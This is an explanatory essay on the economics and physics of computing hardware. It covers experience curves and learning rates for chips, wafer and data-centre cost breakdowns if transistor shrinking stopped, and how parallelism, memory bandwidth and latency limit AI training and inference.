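A lower price raises output even if buyers spend no more. If spending grows at rate s and the price falls at rate m, output grows at s + m, so b = m ÷ (s + m). With constant spending, b is 1 and the learning rate is 50%, no matter how fast the technology improves or why.

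Epoch AI's figures for AI chips show how much the estimated learning rate depends on spending growth. Between early 2023 and late 2025, quarterly spending rose about 16-fold and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the performance sold per quarter rose 40-fold. If cumulative output grew as fast as quarterly sales, the learning rate was about 16%. If spending had stayed flat while the chips improved just as much, the same calculation would have given 50%.

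Wafer area avoids most of this circularity, because making chips denser or faster doesn't increase the area processed. It is also closer to what a factory practises. However, a curve based on wafer area can forecast only the cost of processing silicon, so the forecaster has to estimate density and operations per transistor separately.

### Does production lower costs?

An experience curve helps forecast how a change in production will affect costs only if production causes costs to fall. The cause could run the other way, since cheaper products sell better. Suppose that costs fall purely because of outside scientific progress and that demand has an elasticity of 1.8. When the price falls at a rate m, sales grow at 1.8 × m, so b = 1 ÷ 1.8, or 0.56. The data would fit an experience curve perfectly, with a learning rate of 32%, even though production had done nothing to lower costs. The elasticities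 for chips that Irwin and Klenow collected range from about 1.4 to 2.3, which gives learning rates of 26% to 39%. The old figure of 28% falls within that range.

Wartime production offers a better test, because governments bought weapons to fight, not because the weapons had become cheaper. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) studied US military production during the Second World War. Production rose and then fell, so cumulative output no longer moved in step with time, according to a summary from INET Oxford, a research institute. The study found that growing experience and a general time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. Our World in Data cites it as showing that experience drove prices down, but leaves out the time trend.

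If half of the yearly fall in cost came from experience and half from outside progress, cost in the constant-output example would take about three years to halve after growth stopped, instead of eight. It is uncertain whether the same split applies to chips, because weapons factories in the 1940s had little in common with a modern chip plant.

The effect of demand may also depend on how close a factory already is to full capacity. Ilzetzki, in *Learning by Necessity*, found that government orders raised productivity at wartime aircraft plants, mostly at those with the tightest limits on capacity. Managers there may have had to find better methods because they couldn't easily expand. If this applies to chips, the 2026 shortage could lower production costs later, even though it raised prices at the time.

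Research is another possible cause. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. On this account, chips kept improving because companies kept hiring more researchers, and progress would have slowed sharply if they had stopped.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* replies that this is hardly surprising. Chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling was a far larger step in absolute terms than the first, and there was no reason to expect it to take the same number of people. The objection is a reasonable explanation of why the effort grew, but it doesn't mean the next doubling will take less effort.

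Research and production are also hard to separate, because sales pay for research. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen argued that experience lowers costs mainly by changing expectations. A company that has sold a lot expects to sell more, so it has more reason to invest in cheaper production. In that case higher output leads to lower costs, but only while the company expects the demand to last. Lafond and colleagues also mention evidence against a central role for production, since some technologies improved considerably before anyone had made many units.

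Walden Rhines, then head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, argues in Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics* that Moore's law is just one case of the learning curve. He plots the cost of a switch against the total number ever made, from mechanical switches through vacuum tubes to transistors, and finds that the cost falls steadily with each doubling of that total. If transistors stop improving, he expects that another device will inevitably continue the curve, because one always has.

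The curve held through several complete changes of technology, which is some reason to trust it. But Sahal's formula implies that any product whose output grows exponentially while its cost falls exponentially would produce the same straight line, so the plot can't show that growing production caused the fall in cost. Rhines also counts memory bits as switches, and by his figures their share of all switches rose from half to 99.6% in the 20 years before he wrote. The curve therefore now reflects almost entirely memory prices, and it could keep falling even if the transistors that do a chip's arithmetic stopped getting cheaper.

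## How chips could get cheaper after transistors stop shrinking

Suppose 2nm were the last process node. Factories would still improve their yields, finish paying for their machines and face more competition. Buyers could keep each chip longer because no better one would replace it. Most of these savings can happen only once. In a favourable case, they would cut the yearly cost of an AI data centre by a little more than half, which is worth less than three years of progress at the recent rate. Only growing experience in manufacturing might keep lowering costs for decades, as it did for solar panels.

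### A wafer from paid-off machines

TSMC spreads the cost of its machines evenly over five years and of its buildings over ten, according to *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (Jones, 2020). A machine that still runs in its sixth year therefore adds no depreciation to a wafer's cost. Jones, whose company sold cost models to the chip industry, reports that the production cost of a wafer then falls by more than half.

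A rough breakdown for 2nm gives a similar result. A wafer sells for about $30,000 and costs around $17,000 to make, according to the earlier estimate from TSMC's margins. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs $28–30 billion at this node. That capacity would produce 3 million wafers in five years. Spreading $29 billion over them gives about $9,700 per wafer, if the buildings are written off over the same five years as the machines.

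TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025), which uses a model Jones developed, puts labour at less than 2% of a wafer's cost and equipment at well over two-thirds. The table assumes equipment accounts for 70% and that this includes maintenance.

| Per 2nm wafer | New machines | Paid-off machines |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $9,700 | $0 |
| Maintenance | $2,200 | $2,200 |
| Materials, power and other costs | $4,800 | $4,800 |
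| Labour | $300 | $300 |
| **Production cost** | **$17,000** | **$7,300** |
| Margin | $13,000 | $13,000 |
| **Price** | **$30,000** | **$20,300** |

The production cost falls by 57%. If TSMC kept the same margin in dollars, the price would fall by 32%. Jones notes that foundries usually keep part of this saving, so the price would probably fall by less than that.

Buyers might get none of the saving from paid-off factories while demand is growing. If they want more chips than the old factories can make, someone has to build a new one, and will do so only if the chip price covers its depreciation. Owners of paid-off factories can then charge the same price. The saving reaches buyers mainly when the old factories can meet demand and their owners compete.

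New factories would also become cheaper per wafer, because their machines would not become obsolete. At an assumed interest rate of 10%, a $29 billion factory has to earn about $12,700 per wafer to recover its cost in five years, but only $6,400 to recover it in fifteen. Even a factory that lasted forever would have to earn $4,800 per wafer to cover the interest, so a longer life can cut the capital cost per wafer by at most about 60%.

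### Yield, design, competition and lithography

Higher yields also give a one-time saving. In the earlier example of an 800 mm² chip, halving defects from 0.1 to 0.05 per cm² would raise the yield from 45% to 67% and cut the silicon cost of a working chip by a third. A perfect yield would cut that cost by 55%, which is the most that higher yields could save. Designers who switch off faulty parts of a chip already get much of this saving.

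Companies could also sell the same design for longer, which would reduce the cost per chip most for chips with few buyers. Suppose a chip costs $500 million to design and sells 500,000 units a year. The design adds $500 to the cost of each chip over two years of sales, or $167 over six years. That difference hardly matters for a chip that sells for $26,000. But if only 20,000 units sell each year, the longer sales period cuts the design cost per chip from $12,500 to about $4,200.

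Competition could lower prices without a change in production. The essay *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues that almost any country can get access to chip technology that is about ten years old, because the trade secrets have spread and the machines are for sale. If the leaders stopped advancing, everyone else would catch up in about a decade. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. If competition pushed it back to the 47.6% of 2019, prices would fall by 36%. But the ten-year rule may not hold for the newest nodes, because they depend on EUV machines from a single supplier.

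A cheaper way of printing patterns would probably reduce the cost of a wafer only modestly. Nanoimprint lithography presses a stamp into a soft layer on the wafer instead of projecting the pattern with light. The equipment is much cheaper than the best optical machines and can print details about as fine, but it is hard to make fast enough for mass production. By the earlier estimate, EUV machines account for about $800 of a wafer's cost, so even free EUV exposures would cut the production cost of a 2nm wafer by only about 5%. Replacing other lithography steps would save more, but the factory would still have to deposit, etch and clean every layer.

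### Flash memory after it stopped shrinking

In the 2010s, manufacturers of flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, stopped shrinking the memory cells and started stacking them in layers. They deposit many thin films, then etch deep holes through the entire stack to create cells in every layer at once. This lets them add layers without repeating the most expensive patterning steps for each one.

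The saving still shrinks as the stack grows. If a wafer costs a fixed amount F plus an amount v for each of L layers, then:

**Cost per bit ∝ (F ÷ L) + v**

Suppose F is 100 times v. Going from 32 to 128 layers cuts the cost per bit by 57%, but going from 128 to 512 cuts it by only 33%. Adding layers can't bring the cost below v unless each layer also becomes cheaper or holds more bits.

Rasgon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) find in *AI Value Chain*, a report from the investment research firm Bernstein, that flash memory prices fell by 20% a year from January 2019 to April 2023. Prices then rose 11.3-fold by May 2026, to more than four times their January 2019 level.

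Neither figure measures production cost well. Prices were at a low point in April 2023, so the 20% may overstate how quickly manufacturing became cheaper, and the later rise came during a shortage. Flash shows that prices can fall for years without smaller cells, but a few years of high demand can more than reverse the decline.

### Old logic nodes

Logic factories keep producing chips at a node long after a newer one arrives, so older nodes should show what happens to wafer costs when a process stays the same. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000* gives estimates for 2020:

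| Per wafer | 16/12nm (introduced 2015) | 5nm (introduced 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Investment per wafer of yearly capacity | $11,220 | $16,746 |
| Capital cost charged in 2020 | $993 | $4,235 |
| Other costs and markup | $2,990 | $12,753 |
| Price | $3,984 | $16,988 |

The 5nm factories cost only 49% more to build for the same output, but their capital charge per wafer was more than four times as high, mostly because they were newer.

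CSET's method builds in a large fall in wafer prices as a node ages, because it sets the price at about four times the capital charge for every node. Jones points out that foundries earn lower margins on new nodes and higher ones on old nodes. He finds CSET's price too high at 5nm and too low at 90nm, the oldest node he discusses, so the true fall in price with age is smaller than the table shows.

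The price of a 3nm wafer seems to have risen from around $20,000 to $26,000 since production began, and TechInsights reports that TSMC now raises its prices every year. Yields have presumably improved over the same period, so this suggests that customers can pay more for the same process even as the factory gets better at it. The first 3nm machines are not yet five years old, so this doesn't show what will happen to prices once they are paid off.

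### Solar panels

Solar panels never depended on shrinking, because they have to be large to collect light. Their price nevertheless fell 281-fold between 1976 and 2019. Our World in Data attributes this to many small improvements. Factories grew, panels converted more of the light into electricity, manufacturers got better at making silicon ingots and wafers, and raw materials became cheaper. Competition also kept profits low.

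Several of these could lower costs in chip factories too. Larger suppliers could make materials more cheaply, and engineers could speed up each manufacturing step without changing the transistor. Unlike the savings from paid-off machines, these improvements can continue for as long as people keep finding them.

Solar became 281 times cheaper over 43 years, but that is only about 12% a year. A 30–50% yearly gain in computation per dollar means that the cost of computation falls by 23–33% a year. Solar also needed cumulative output to grow by about 40% a year throughout, starting from almost nothing. Advanced chipmaking is already a huge industry, so each further doubling of cumulative output requires far more factories. If cumulative wafer output doubled five more times and chips matched solar's learning rate of 24%, a wafer would become about four times cheaper to make. Twenty doublings,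 as in solar, would require a million times the cumulative output.

Solar manufacturers passed most of their savings on to customers because many companies sold similar panels. But in contract chipmaking, one company earns nearly three-quarters of the revenue, so a similar fall in production costs could mostly raise that company's profits.

### The chip's share of a data centre

Even a very cheap chip has to go into a server and a building with power and cooling. Bernstein's October 2026 update estimates that a data centre with Nvidia's new Rubin chips costs about $39.5 billion per gigawatt of power capacity. Multiplying its figures for one rack by the 3,557 racks that a gigawatt can supply gives this breakdown:

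| Part | Billions of dollars per gigawatt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, without their memory | 14.1 | 36% |
| Memory and storage | 6.4 | 16% |
| Networking | 4.2 | 11% |
| Rest of the racks | 2.1 | 5% |
| Land and buildings | 4.5 | 11% |
| Power equipment | 3.2 | 8% |
| Cooling | 1.8 | 5% |
| Other electrical and mechanical equipment | 3.2 | 8% |

If GPUs became ten times cheaper and nothing else changed, the total cost would fall by 32%, so a dollar of investment would buy about 1.5 times as much computation.

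Cheaper wafers would have an even smaller direct effect. For Nvidia's previous generation, *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports that foundries receive 2.5–3% of the data center investment for making the GPUs, or about $1.1 billion per gigawatt. Halving the price of those wafers would save less than 2% of the investment. Most of what buyers pay for a GPU is the designer's margin, about 70% for Nvidia in Bernstein's model.

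The estimates are uncertain, mainly because of memory. In June, Rasgon and colleagues put the total at $47 billion. The October figure is lower largely because Bernstein cut its price forecast for the stacked memory beside each GPU and assumed less flash storage in each rack. The split between computers and buildings is more stable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, though its figures are for a gigawatt of server power rather than a gigawatt for the whole site.

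### What could make the rest cheaper

Memory could become cheaper once the shortage ends, and memory factories, like logic factories, would benefit from paid-off machines. Construction costs also vary a lot between countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that building a 400-megawatt data centre, without the computers, costs about $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States. This suggests a 40% saving is technically possible, although some of the difference comes from wages and land prices that builders elsewhere can't copy.

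Data centres would also stay useful for longer if chips stopped changing. A Rubin rack draws 220 kilowatts, compared with 130 for the previous generation, so operators often need new power and cooling equipment to install newer racks. If each set of racks needed the same power and cooling as the last, one building could house several sets in turn.

The largest saving may come from keeping computers for longer. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $13 billion a year if its computing hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Today, an operator may replace a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity and space. If no better chip were available, the operator could keep the old one until it failed or became too expensive to maintain.

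A worked example combines these savings, using 8% interest and a 20-year life for the buildings and their equipment. In the favourable case, the margin on GPUs falls from 70% to 30%, memory prices halve, construction costs fall by 40%, and racks last 15 years instead of five.

| Yearly cost per gigawatt | Current costs | Favourable case at a fixed node |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | $6.7 billion | $1.8 billion |
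| Buildings, power equipment and cooling | $1.3 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Electricity | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| **Total** | **$9.3 billion** | **$3.9 billion** |

The same computation would cost 58% less, so a dollar would buy 2.4 times as much. At a yearly gain of 40%, the middle of the recent range, chips improve that much in about 2.6 years. Keeping the racks for 15 years would by itself bring the total down to $5.7 billion, but that lifespan is one of the least certain assumptions. The companies that Bernstein lists write off their servers over two to six years, and nobody has run large numbers of modern AI chips at high load for 15 years.

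### The floor set by electricity

Electricity makes up 14% of the yearly cost in the first case and a third in the second. Even if the hardware and buildings were free, computation in the first case would be only about seven times cheaper than it is now.

This limit depends on the price of power. Bernstein assumes that power costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which it considers high, and that the site runs at full power all year. Epoch AI uses 8.34 cents and assumes that servers draw 71% of their capacity on average, which puts the electricity cost at about $0.6 billion a year. At that cost, computation would be nearly 15 times cheaper if the hardware were free.

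Cheaper electricity would lower the cost floor, and so would chips that use less energy per operation. Designers could still achieve some of these energy savings at a fixed node. As chips became cheaper, buyers could also afford to run more of them at low voltage, buying extra silicon to save power. The price of the chip would therefore still matter.

### Will the price of computing flatten?

The argument that chips will stop getting cheaper starts with the rising cost of silicon. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5nm, little more than half the cost at 2nm. Manufacturers could reuse 60–70% of their equipment at the last major transition, but far less at the newest nodes. Density gains used to offset such increases, but there would be no further gains after a final node.

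All the one-time savings also have limits. Yield can't exceed 100%, depreciation can't fall below zero, and a company can't sell below cost for long. Savings from experience have no such limit, but each further one requires another doubling of cumulative output. Longer-lived chips would slow those doublings and leave manufacturers with less money for research. If operators replaced their chips every 15 years instead of every five, replacement sales would fall by two-thirds.

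*Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* extends this argument to the rest of computing. As chips stop improving, engineers will turn to cooling, power and the connections between chips, until they have found the best designs for those too. In the essay's forecast, progress ends in perhaps 30 years, and the real price of useful computing then stays roughly constant. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that another technology will take over. Analogue computers are easily disturbed by heat and interference, and the parts of an optical computer are 10 to 100 times larger than transistors. Optical computing still seems the most promising alternative, because one beam of light can carry many signals at once.

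The argument from rising factory costs is the weakest part of this case, because much of the increase came from moving to new nodes, which required new machines and more process steps. A manufacturer that stayed at one node could keep its machines, so the cost per unit of chip area would probably stop rising and might fall.

The argument about limits is more convincing. Each known saving runs out, and the worked example suggests that these savings are small compared with what the industry has been achieving every few years. But this doesn't rule out savings nobody has thought of yet. One reader of the essay objected that much of it assumes that if something were possible, someone would already have done it. Moore's law depended on a long series of improvements that each worked only for a time. In 1975 Moore saw that chips had almost no wasted space left to remove, but density kept doubling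 for four more decades.

The price of computing could be low even if it stays flat. The essay itself predicts that computing will become very cheap once chips stop improving, because competition would remove monopoly profits and owners could use the same hardware for decades.

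## Why parallel workloads gain from more transistors

Extra transistors help a chip's buyer only if the software can use them in parallel. Many ordinary programs can't, because most of their steps need the result of an earlier one. AI models consist mainly of matrix multiplications, whose billions of operations are mostly independent, so they can use a huge number of arithmetic units at once. Adding units helps much less when they have to wait for data. This already happens when a model generates text, and it will probably limit very large training runs too.

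### Pollack's rule

A core is the part of a processor that runs one sequence of instructions. In the late 1990s Fred Pollack of Intel compared generations of the company's processors and found a rule of thumb:

**Speed of one core ∝ √(number of transistors in the core)**

Doubling a core's transistors makes it only about 1.4 times as fast. The extra transistors let the core predict which instructions will come next, run some of them early and keep more data close by. But the core can run only a limited number of instructions early when most of them depend on the results of recent ones.

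A designer could use extra transistors to build more cores instead of one larger core. With 16 times as many transistors, a single large core would be about four times as fast, while 16 small cores could do up to 16 times as much work in the same time. The small cores would reach that figure only if the program splits evenly among them.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Few programs split perfectly. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part that can't be split limits the whole program. If a share p of the work can run on N units at once and the rest has to run on one, then:

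**Speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N)**

Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card has 16,384 units for 32-bit arithmetic. The formula gives very different results for two programs that both look highly parallel:

| Parallel share of the work | Speedup on 16,384 units | Speedup on 32,768 units | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19.98 | 19.99 | 20 |
| 99.99% | 6,210 | 7,662 | 10,000 |

If the 95% program takes 100 minutes on one unit, it will still take at least five minutes however many units the buyer adds. Even the 99.99% program uses only 38% of the first machine's capacity, and doubling the number of units makes the program 23% faster.

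Amdahl's law and Pollack's rule together imply that sixteen small cores outperform one large core with the same number of transistors only if more than 80% of the work is parallel. This is why a laptop has a few large cores and a GPU has thousands of small units.

John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories replied to Amdahl in 1988. His team had achieved speedups of more than 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors, because they gave the larger machine larger problems. Amdahl's formula assumes a problem of fixed size. If q is the share of the parallel machine's running time that goes to parallel work, then:

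**Scaled speedup = (1 − q) + q × N**

With q = 95% and 16,384 units, the speedup is about 15,600. The two laws are consistent because p is the share of running time spent on parallel work when the program runs on one unit, and q is that share when it runs on many. A program that spends 95% of its time on parallel work on 16,384 units would spend 99.9997% of its time on that work on one unit.

Gustafson observed that people use more computing power to solve larger problems, and that the serial part of the work often stays about the same size while the parallel part grows. AI developers have done this, training larger models on more data as they got more chips. But Amdahl's limit still applies when someone is waiting for one answer, or when a training run has to finish by a certain date.

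### Counting the operations in a matrix multiplication

A neural network is a series of layers, and each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of learned numbers called weights. For two matrices of two rows and two columns, the product is:

**c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁**

**c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂**

**c₂₁ = a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁**

**c₂₂ = a₂₁b₁₂ + a₂₂b₂₂**

None of the eight multiplications depends on the result of another, so eight units can do them all at once. Four units can then do the four additions. In general, multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes m × k × n multiplications and almost as many additions.

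During training of the 180-billion-parameter model Falcon, a single GPU multiplied a 6,144 × 12,288 matrix of weights by inputs for 2,048 tokens, each a column of 12,288 numbers (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024, *Data movement limits to frontier model training*). The result contains 12.6 million numbers, each the sum of 12,288 products. That makes about 155 billion independent multiplications, which take an Nvidia A100 about a millisecond. A chip with unlimited arithmetic units could in principle finish in 15 steps, one for all the multiplications and 14 to add the products in pairs.

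Other calculations in the network add much less to the total computation. For example, applying a simple function to each number takes thousands of times fewer operations than the matrix multiplication before it, because the matrices are around 10,000 numbers wide.

### Spreading the work over many chips

A large model trains on thousands of chips. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate the gradient, which describes how changing each weight would affect the model's errors. They then adjust the weights slightly and start on the next batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe four ways to divide this work:

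| Method | How the chips divide the work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Each copy of the model processes part of the batch | The copies have to combine their gradients after every batch |
| Tensor parallelism | Each chip holds part of every weight matrix | The chips have to combine partial results within every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Each chip holds a few of the layers | Chips sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties |
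| Expert parallelism | Each chip holds some of the "experts", parts of a layer that each process only some tokens | Tokens have to travel to the right expert |

Data parallelism is the simplest form of parallelism. The gradient for a batch is an average over its tokens, so each copy of the model can work on different text and exchange results only at the end of the batch. But each copy then has to receive about two numbers per weight, which is about 720 gigabytes per batch for a model with 180 billion weights in a 16-bit format.

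In a pipeline, most chips would be idle if the whole batch moved from layer to layer together. Developers therefore cut it into smaller pieces, or microbatches. With s stages and m microbatches, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for this share of the time:

**Idle share = (s − 1) ÷ (s − 1 + m)**

Eight stages would be idle 88% of the time with one microbatch but 18% with 32. Newer schedules can remove nearly all of this idle time by filling the gaps with other parts of the gradient calculation.

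Large training runs combine these methods, since splitting the work along several dimensions requires less communication than splitting it very finely along one.

### Saving energy with many slow units

Parallel work also saves energy. A slower circuit can run at a lower voltage, and the energy per switch falls with the square of the voltage. Lowering the clock speed without lowering the voltage doesn't reduce the energy per switch. Suppose that halving the clock speed lets a designer lower the voltage from 0.9 to 0.65 volts. Each operation then takes 48% less energy. Two slow units do as much work as one fast unit on about half the power, but need twice the silicon.

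Only parallel workloads can use more transistors at a lower clock speed to save energy without slowing down, because a sequential program would take twice as long at half the clock speed. An H100 runs at just under 2 GHz, less than half the clock speed of a fast desktop CPU. A GPU also saves energy by using one control circuit to direct many arithmetic units, so it doesn't have to fetch and decode a separate instruction for each.

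Dark silicon, the transistors that a chip doesn't have enough power to run, limits the gain. If three generations each double the density but cut the energy per switch only by a factor of 1.4, a chip with a fixed power limit has eight times as many transistors but can do only 2.7 times as much switching per second. At the old clock speed, about two-thirds of the chip would have to stay dark. Running the whole chip at about a third of the old speed would give the same throughput, or somewhat more if the voltage could also fall.

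In 2011 Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues forecast that more than half of a chip would have to stay powered off at the 8nm node. AI chips have largely avoided this by using more power. Nvidia's P100 drew 300 watts in 2016, while a GB300 can draw about 1,400. Their matrix units also do more arithmetic per joule. Heat still limits these chips, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had to lower the clock speeds in their simulations to match what GPUs sustain under heavy load without overheating.

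### The roofline model

An arithmetic unit is useful only while it has numbers to work on. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, use a measure called arithmetic intensity:

**Arithmetic intensity = operations performed ÷ bytes moved to or from memory**

The roofline model uses this to estimate the highest speed that a chip can reach on a given task:

**Attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)**

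Attainable speed rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. Nvidia's B200 peaks at about 2,200 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists its memory bandwidth as 8 terabytes per second. The B200 therefore needs at least 275 operations per byte to reach its peak, and below that, memory bandwidth limits its speed.

The Falcon matrix from above gives an example of each case. In training, the chip multiplies the matrix by inputs for 2,048 tokens at once. When a model writes text for one user, it produces one token at a time, because each new token depends on the previous ones. The chip then has to read the same weights for a single column of inputs:

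| 16-bit arithmetic on a B200 | Training, 2,048 tokens | Writing text, one token |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 309 billion | 151 million |
| Data moved | 226 MB | 151 MB |
| Operations per byte | 1,365 | 1 |
| Time for the arithmetic at peak speed | 141 µs | 0.07 µs |
| Time to move the data | 28 µs | 19 µs |
| Highest share of peak speed | 100% | 0.4% |

In training, arithmetic takes five times as long as moving the data, so a chip with twice as many arithmetic units would finish in almost half the time. Doubling the units would not speed up text generation for a single user, because the chip has to read all of the model's weights for every token. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which a B200 can read at most 57 times per second, however much arithmetic it can perform.

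Reading the user's prompt is more like training, since the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) call this phase prefill and the token-by-token phase decode. They also note that no GPU or TPU had yet been designed solely for running language models. Gholami and colleagues compared GPT-2, which generates one token at a time, with BERT-Base, which processes a whole text at once, on an Intel CPU. For texts of the same length, the two models needed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer.

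### Serving many users at once

A company that serves many users can process their requests together, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for every user's next token. For the Falcon matrix, about 295 requests would be enough to reach the B200's peak speed. Using 4-bit numbers hardly changes the number of requests needed, because the peak speed rises about fourfold while the weights shrink to a quarter of the size.

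Larger batches make each user wait longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems from MLPerf, an industry benchmark. With five requests at a time, a system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens per second, about 61 times as many, but each user got only 32. One request in ten also took more than nine seconds to produce its first token. A single figure for a chip's speed, even an accurate one, can therefore be a poor guide to what users experience.

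Memory capacity also limits the batch size. The chip stores intermediate results for every token of a conversation in the KV cache to avoid recalculating them. In a model like Meta's Llama 3 70B, this takes about 0.33 megabytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 33 gigabytes. The caches of 295 such conversations would fill the memory of 54 B200s. The chip also has to read each conversation's cache separately, so a larger batch doesn't raise the arithmetic intensity of that part of the work.

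In a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius, moving old caches to a shared store of flash drives raised output 3.7-fold on the same GPUs, Nexithon Technologies reports. The test ran 512 coding sessions on eight B300 GPUs for eight hours. Without the shared store, 60% of the GPUs' prefill work was recalculating text they had already processed. WEKA sells such storage and had an interest in the result, but the mechanism is plausible. SemiAnalysis also finds that long conversations strain the GPU's memory and force operators to move caches elsewhere.

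### Why memory has lagged behind arithmetic

Gholami and colleagues compared about 20 years of server hardware. Peak arithmetic speed grew threefold every two years (about 60,000-fold over the whole period), memory bandwidth 1.6-fold (about 100-fold overall) and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold (about 30-fold overall).

More recent chips show a smaller gap. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that 16-bit speed rose about sevenfold from the A100 to the B200, while memory bandwidth rose about fourfold. Adding the H100 shows when the balance changed:

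| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Operations per byte needed for peak speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 310 | 2.0 | 155 | 80 GB |
| H100 (2022) | 990 | 3.35 | 296 | 80 GB |
| B200 (2024) | 2,200 | 8.0 | 275 | 180 GB |

The gap between 16-bit arithmetic and memory bandwidth widened only between the A100 and the H100. From the H100 to the B200, bandwidth grew slightly faster than arithmetic. This suggests that chipmakers can stop the gap from growing for at least a generation if they spend enough on memory, although Ma and Patterson expect it to keep growing.

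Nvidia increased memory bandwidth by using more and faster high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips beside the processor. The H100 generation has five stacks per GPU and the Blackwell generation has eight. This is expensive because taller stacks are harder to make. Before the 2026 shortage, ordinary DRAM was getting cheaper, but the cost of HBM per gigabyte rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, according to Ma and Patterson.

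Memory bandwidth lags behind arithmetic capacity partly because data usually enters a chip along its edges. Doubling a chip's width and height gives it four times the area for arithmetic units but only twice the edge length for memory connections. Stacking memory on top of the processor would avoid this limit, but stacked chips are harder to cool. Ma and Patterson suggest running such processors slowly to limit heat, since decode needs little arithmetic.

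DRAM capacity is limited by how far manufacturers can shrink the capacitors in its cells. Each cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, which a transistor connects to a long wire when the chip reads the bit. If the capacitor holds too little charge, the voltage on the wire changes too little to detect. Manufacturers have therefore had to make the capacitor taller as they made it narrower. It is now dozens of times as tall as it is wide, which makes it difficult to etch and fill. Capacity per DRAM chip used to quadruple every three to six years, but Ma and Patterson note that the latest quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten.

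They see flash memory as one way around this. A stack of flash chips could hold 512 gigabytes, ten times as much as a comparable HBM stack, and deliver data at the same rate. But flash wears out with repeated writing and takes much longer to start each read. It would suit a model's weights, which don't change while the model is running, but not its KV caches.

Another option is to keep the weights in SRAM on the processor. Groq and Cerebras built chips this way, but language models became too large for the SRAM, and both companies later had to add external DRAM.

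### Limits on very large training runs

Training has plenty of parallel work, but dividing it among more chips increases communication. One chip's share of a matrix multiplication is like a cube whose volume represents the arithmetic and whose surface represents the data to move. If eight times as many chips share the same work, each cube has an eighth of the volume but a quarter of the surface, so each operation requires twice as much data movement.

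Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled how large a three-month training run can get before utilisation falls noticeably. With H100s in groups of eight, the fall starts at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, which would take roughly 2.5 million H100s running at their peak 16-bit speed. Beyond this point, adding chips still helps, but less and less. When bandwidth is the limit, eight times as many chips typically do only about four times as much work.

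Latency, the delay before a message or calculation can finish however small it is, sets a harder limit. The argument follows Amdahl's law:

- The model in this calculation has 100 blocks of two matrix multiplications each. The chips have to go through them in order, once forwards and once backwards, which makes 400 steps per batch.
- Each step takes at least 9 microseconds, so a batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion batches.
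- At 4 million tokens per batch, the model can train on about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A common rule for efficient training is 20 tokens per weight, which allows about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ weights.
- Training takes about six operations per weight and token, so the largest possible run is about 2 × 10³¹ operations, no matter how many chips the developer buys.

Larger batches would raise this limit, because each step would do more work. But a larger batch only makes the estimate of the gradient more precise, and at some point extra precision hardly helps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this approximation:

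**Progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)**

At the critical batch size, a step makes half of the maximum progress. Doubling the batch raises that to two-thirds, so twice as much work brings only a third more progress. The critical size grows during training and for better models, but researchers disagree on how quickly. The answer matters more than any plausible improvement in hardware:

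| Assumption | Size of run at which utilisation starts to fall (operations) |
|---|---|
| H100s in groups of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Latency ten times lower | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Fast links between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Lower latency and fast links together | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Current hardware, but critical batch size grows much faster | 3 × 10³³ |

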